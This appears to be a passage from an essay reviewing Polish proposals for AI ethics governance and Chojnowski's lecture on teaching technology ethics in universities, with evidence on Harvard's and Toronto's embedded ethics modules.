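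In the SHERPA guidelines, Brey and colleagues recommend ethics training and an "ethics leader" at every level of an organisation, with the leader on the board responsible for ethical practice throughout. Iwona Karkliniewska similarly suggests in the GRAI report that programmers, ethicists, lawyers and managers analyse risks together, with the results included in regular reports to management. These measures cannot make anyone care about fairness, but they make it harder for managers to say that they did not know about a problem.

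### The recommendations to central government

The GRAI report ends with Robert Sroka's recommendations to central government. He thinks the public sector should set an example and expect its private partners to follow recognised ethical principles.

His main proposal is a Central AI Ethics Council, based at a ministry or the Prime Minister's Chancellery, to advise national and local administration and other public institutions. It would develop common standards, train officials, publish reports and investigate complaints of ethical abuse. Public bodies would consult it before introducing AI systems and at intervals afterwards, so the benefits office in the example would have to submit its ranking system for an opinion.

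Sroka also wants a list of the public institutions whose AI systems affect society most, such as the social insurer ZUS, the national health fund NFZ, the police and the courts. An independent panel of experts would review their systems at the outset and periodically afterwards. This would provide some of the outside scrutiny that Ayling and Chapman found missing from voluntary tools.

The council would be only advisory, which is a weakness. Sroka does not propose letting it halt a system or penalise an institution that ignores its opinion. His proposal on public funding has more force. Companies and public bodies that apply for state aid, including grants, would have to address ethics in their applications and while carrying out their projects. A funding agency can refuse money to an applicant without a convincing plan, provided that its assessors know enough to recognise one.

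The council could also take up complaints outside the remit of the regulator, KRiBSI. If the city's ranking system complied with every rule but regularly left the poorest families waiting, the council could still object to it on ethical grounds.

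## How he would teach technology ethics

Sroka's proposals depend on officials and grant assessors being able to recognise ethical problems. On 15 October 2024, at the VI Akademickie Forum Jakości, a forum on the quality of higher education, Chojnowski outlined how universities could teach this skill. He organised the lecture around five questions: why teach technology ethics, to whom, with what aims, what to include and how. Most points on his slides are only a line or two long, so the slides give his conclusions more fully than his arguments.

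### Four views of technology

Chojnowski begins with the role of technology in society, using four views from the philosopher Steven Umbrello's book *Technology Ethics*. Instrumentalists see technology as a neutral tool, and AI as something like a hammer or a knife. Determinists think technology shapes how people behave and that people have no influence over it. Constructivists see technology as a product of social forces and study those forces instead of the tools. Chojnowski sides with the interactionists, who see technology as a system or as part of society's infrastructure. They accept parts of the instrumental and constructivist views, reject determinism and stress responsible design.

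The city office that ranks benefit applications shows how the views differ. An instrumentalist would blame any harm on clerks who misuse the ranking. A determinist would consider automated ranking inevitable and blame nobody, while a constructivist would look at the budget cuts that made the city want to automate. An interactionist would accept that clerks and budgets matter, but would add that the designers decided which households appear at the top of the screen, which influences whom the clerks help first. The designers could have decided differently, so they share responsibility for the result.

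Zofia Dzik of the CET has described technology differently. In *Dr D. Kaczorowska-Spychalska w międzynarodowej radzie CET*, a University of Lodz announcement about the centre's programme council, she called technology neither good nor bad and said that people label it according to the purposes they use it for. This is close to the instrumental view, though it was only a brief remark for a press item. A teacher who started from her remark would have more to say to users than to designers.

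There is also evidence that designers have less power than the interactionist view might suggest. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which software engineers' ethical concerns were typically about how others would use a technology, which the engineers could do little to influence. Teaching programmers to notice harm will achieve little if managers and customers make the decisions that cause it. Chojnowski allows for this, since he also assigns duties to boards and regulators in his account of AI governance.

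### Three classes of AI problems

The interactionist view brings a wide range of problems into the subject. Chojnowski sorts them into three classes, based on the work of Bernd Stahl, a computing ethics researcher who worked on the SHERPA project.

The problems of machine learning come from the technique itself. A biased algorithm can discriminate, and an opaque deep-learning system can produce results that are hard to verify. Correlations between apparently neutral data can threaten privacy, as when a shopping history may reveal that a customer is pregnant.

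Chojnowski also lists broader problems of life in a digital world, including people's declining sense of control, unemployment, surveillance, manipulation, damage to democracy, the growing carbon footprint of AI infrastructure, and the concentration of power and capital by monopolists. A developer can reduce bias by correcting the training data but cannot break up a monopoly, so these problems need political action as well as better engineering.

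Metaphysical problems concern the status of AI and human nature. Chojnowski includes in this group human enhancement, the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks) and the risk that superintelligence, which would far surpass people, will emerge. He asks what legal status a general AI would have and what kind of being it would be.

The label "metaphysical" suits the question of whether a machine could be a person. But whether a company will build a system that nobody can control, and who could stop it, are questions of engineering and law, and they would remain even if philosophers settled every dispute about machine minds. They are also more urgent now than in October 2024, because AI systems have become far more capable. The Humanites Institute's charter already treats the shutdown of unsafe AI as a matter for present-day institutions.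 A lecturer who followed the classification literally might keep superintelligence for philosophy seminars and teach future engineers only about bias and privacy.

Chojnowski lists all three classes as reasons to care about responsible development, and he does not dismiss the metaphysical class as speculation. Since he rejects determinism, he has grounds for thinking that people can influence whether and how superintelligence arrives. Discussing the risk of superintelligence alongside the concentration of power would fit his approach better.

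### Why law is not enough

Chojnowski argues that universities responding to these problems should teach ethics as well as the AI Act. He draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who regards both law and ethics as key components of the system of norms for technology. Law determines what is allowed, while ethics suggests what people should do to live in a better world. Chojnowski compares technology ethics to a moral compass that shows the direction technology should take.

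The distinction explains why a lawful product can still be a bad idea, but it makes ethics sound more optional than it is. Some moral duties hold whether or not the law enforces them. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes a Harvard class in which students learned to separate morally obligatory acts from supererogatory ones, which are good but go beyond duty. The students then discussed whether software companies are obliged to design for people with disabilities. A student who had learned only that ethics makes the world better might assume that such design is always just a kindness.

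### Who should learn, and what

Chojnowski thinks technology ethics is relevant to at least philosophy, computer science, law, management and the sciences that use AI in research. Students, lecturers and researchers all need it. He concludes that universities should offer different courses for different subjects, levels and audiences.

Chojnowski wants students to know the main ethical theories, be able to argue in ethical terms and understand that dilemmas exist. In a particular case, they should notice who has a stake in the technology and which values may conflict, and respond appropriately. He also wants them to prioritize ethical questions and solve them at the design stage, with methods such as Ethics by Design. His most distinctive aim is a "programmer's ethos", in which people treat virtues as skills and stop seeing ethics as a formality. He applies this to universities' own research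 projects too.

The content follows from four senses of "technology ethics". His warnings about one-sided teaching, which he lists separately, correspond closely to these senses.

| Sense of technology ethics | What it involves | What goes wrong when it is taught alone |
|---|---|---|
| Branch of philosophy | Theoretical and critical reflection | Too much abstraction |
| Tool of self-regulation | Voluntary codes | Superficiality and formalism |
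| Practical competence | Turning the requirements of ethics and law into design practice | Procedure without commitment |
| Self-development | Cultivating an ethos and practical wisdom | Moral sensitivity without theory or codes, which he calls ignorance |

He adds that people who can recognise a problem but cannot solve it in their own profession are incompetent.

In his chapter for GRAI, Sroka uses "practical wisdom" to mean the judgement people need when general principles do not settle a case. For example, a privacy rule may not determine how much location data a health service may collect during an epidemic.

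Chojnowski gives no example of a course that failed because it was one-sided, but one study offers some support for his concern about practical competence. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) found that students who had taken ethics courses scored higher on personal effectiveness (regression coefficient 0.30) and on techno-solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical solutions (0.17). Ethics teaching may give some students more confidence without making them more critical. However, these are only correlations, and the researchers did not know what kind of ethics teaching the students had received.

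Chojnowski also wants teachers to consider politics, because many of the problems concern whole communities and institutions. He suggests that ethics deals with individual conduct and with goodness, rightness and justice, while political philosophy deals with how society is organised and with legality, order and stability. The boundary is less clear than this, because justice is also a central subject of political philosophy, and the Harvard class on design for disabled people used John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity.

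A course also has to balance philosophy with technology, and lasting theory with current practice. Chojnowski takes this advice from a paper by Tuovinen and Rohunen on teaching AI ethics to engineering students.

### Embedded EthiCS at Harvard

Chojnowski's main example of how to teach the subject is Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard programme that places short ethics modules inside ordinary computer science courses. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist, and Alison Simmons, a philosopher, founded it in 2017. Harvard already had two electives that combined computing with ethics, each with 140 to 150 applicants for 24 to 36 places. But the teachers noticed that even committed students soon forgot about ethics when working on a technical task, so the founders decided to make ethical thinking a habit throughout the degree.

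For each course, a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in philosophy works with the professor to find an ethical issue in the technical material. They prepare an assignment and case studies for one or two class sessions. The modules teach students to identify ethical problems, reason about them and explain their conclusions.

In the machine learning module, students examined an employer whose hiring practices made business sense but produced results that correlated with applicants' race. They compared anti-classification theories of discrimination, which object to treating people differently because of their group, with anti-subordination theories, which object to practices that keep a disadvantaged group in a lower position. The employer's practices might count as discrimination only under the second. Students then used philosophy to design a fairer hiring algorithm and defend their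 choices.

Chojnowski describes the approach as modular, distributed and reinforced, meaning that the modules are spread across the programme and later ones build on the habit that earlier ones began. This suits his aim of changing how people design technology, but it is less suited to teaching theory. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) repeats the criticism that embedded ethics lacks an overarching framework to guide decisions across contexts. One or two sessions per course leave little time for the main ethical theories, so a university that wanted to cover all four of Chojnowski's senses would probably need a separate course as well.

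The choice of cases matters too. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) notes that many modules use rare disasters, which can make morality seem like an occasional professional concern. One Harvard class discussed a self-driving car that dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it’s possible. Ethically, it’s complicated* (2025). Other Harvard exercises cover more ordinary work, such as explaining why a website should be accessible to people with disabilities.

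### Evidence on embedded teaching

Harvard tested the programme in 14 courses between spring 2017 and spring 2018. In surveys after the sessions, at least 80% of respondents in every course listed agreed that the class was interesting. Between 60% and 100%, depending on the course, agreed that it had helped them think more clearly about the moral issues. Grosz and colleagues had no control group and did not test students' reasoning, so these figures show mainly that students liked the classes. Even that approval may not have lasted, as Lattman reported in *What’s Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, a 2023 article in Harvard's student newspaper, that few students took the programme seriously.

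The University of Toronto carried out a stronger study in 2021, which Somerset summarises in *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*. In one programming course, 217 students took two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing, in which they argued for the position of an assigned group, such as health professionals. A control group of 624 students took a different programming course without the modules. Both groups rated their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them on a scale with a maximum of 42 points.

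| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Students who took the modules | 28.14 | 32.39 |
| Control group | 27.87 | 28.21 |

The students who took the modules gained about four points more than the control group. This is good evidence that the modules raised interest and confidence, though the researchers did not assign students at random and the groups differed. For example, women made up 38% of the control group and 24% of the students who took the modules. Students may also have become more confident without learning to reason well.

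Researchers at Northeastern University also reported positive results from a similar programme in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022). But they noted that the popularity of embedded ethics had grown faster than the evidence of its benefits.

Later work at Toronto challenges Grosz and colleagues' expectation that repeated modules in the Harvard programme would have a compounding effect. In a 2023 study that Abdalla and colleagues summarise, taking several modules in one semester did not raise students' confidence further. Scores fell between semesters, and new modules brought them back to the earlier level. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* describes a modest number of modules at intervals as possibly sufficient, which would help universities with few staff. These findings support Chojnowski's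 emphasis on reinforcement, but suggest that reinforcement maintains a gain rather than increasing it.

It is much less certain whether students act differently afterwards. A 2024 Toronto study suggested that modules can help students recognise and handle ethical issues on work placements, but the researchers said more research was needed. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from institutions that taught some AI ethics. Most put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical issues when looking for jobs. One respondent was willing to accept an internship from Satan to avoid homelessness. The sample was small and had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so the survey does not prove that the teaching failed, but it does suggest that Chojnowski's "programmer's ethos" will have to compete with graduates'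 need to earn a living.

### Obstacles, and the CET's own teaching

Chojnowski lists six possible barriers:

- people do not see the problem, dismiss the need or have no incentive to act;
- they lack interdisciplinary skills or are unwilling to cooperate;
- disciplines think about and solve problems in different ways;
- there are too few staff;
- the institution gives no support;
- ethics does not count towards grades.

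Harvard's experience suggests that some of these obstacles are easier to remove than others. Grades are the simplest to address. Grosz and colleagues recommend an assignment that counts towards the final mark, however little, because it shows students that the professor takes ethics seriously. In the Toronto study, the written activity was worth 1%. Lecturers have also become more interested. The founders once had to work hard to persuade computer scientists to accept a module, but since ChatGPT arrived, demand has exceeded what the programme can supply, as its director, Matthew Kopec, told the Harvard Gazette.

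Staff shortages are harder to solve. One philosopher can handle three or four courses a term, but philosophy departments need their doctoral students for their own teaching. Harvard therefore hires postdoctoral researchers, which costs money. In its large introductory course, it adds short explanations and ethical questions to the problem sets. A university with few philosophers could copy this, although students would miss the discussion where they have to defend their views.

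According to the University of Lodz, the CET's founders planned to spread methods for designing technology in line with values, but the announcement mentions no courses. Chojnowski's biography in the GRAI report lists none either, and the teaching example in his lecture comes from Harvard, not the CET. A Polish university that wanted to try his curriculum could evaluate it much as Toronto did, by surveying a class with the modules and a similar class without them. It could also give both classes an unfamiliar case to analyse, to test their reasoning as well as their confidence.
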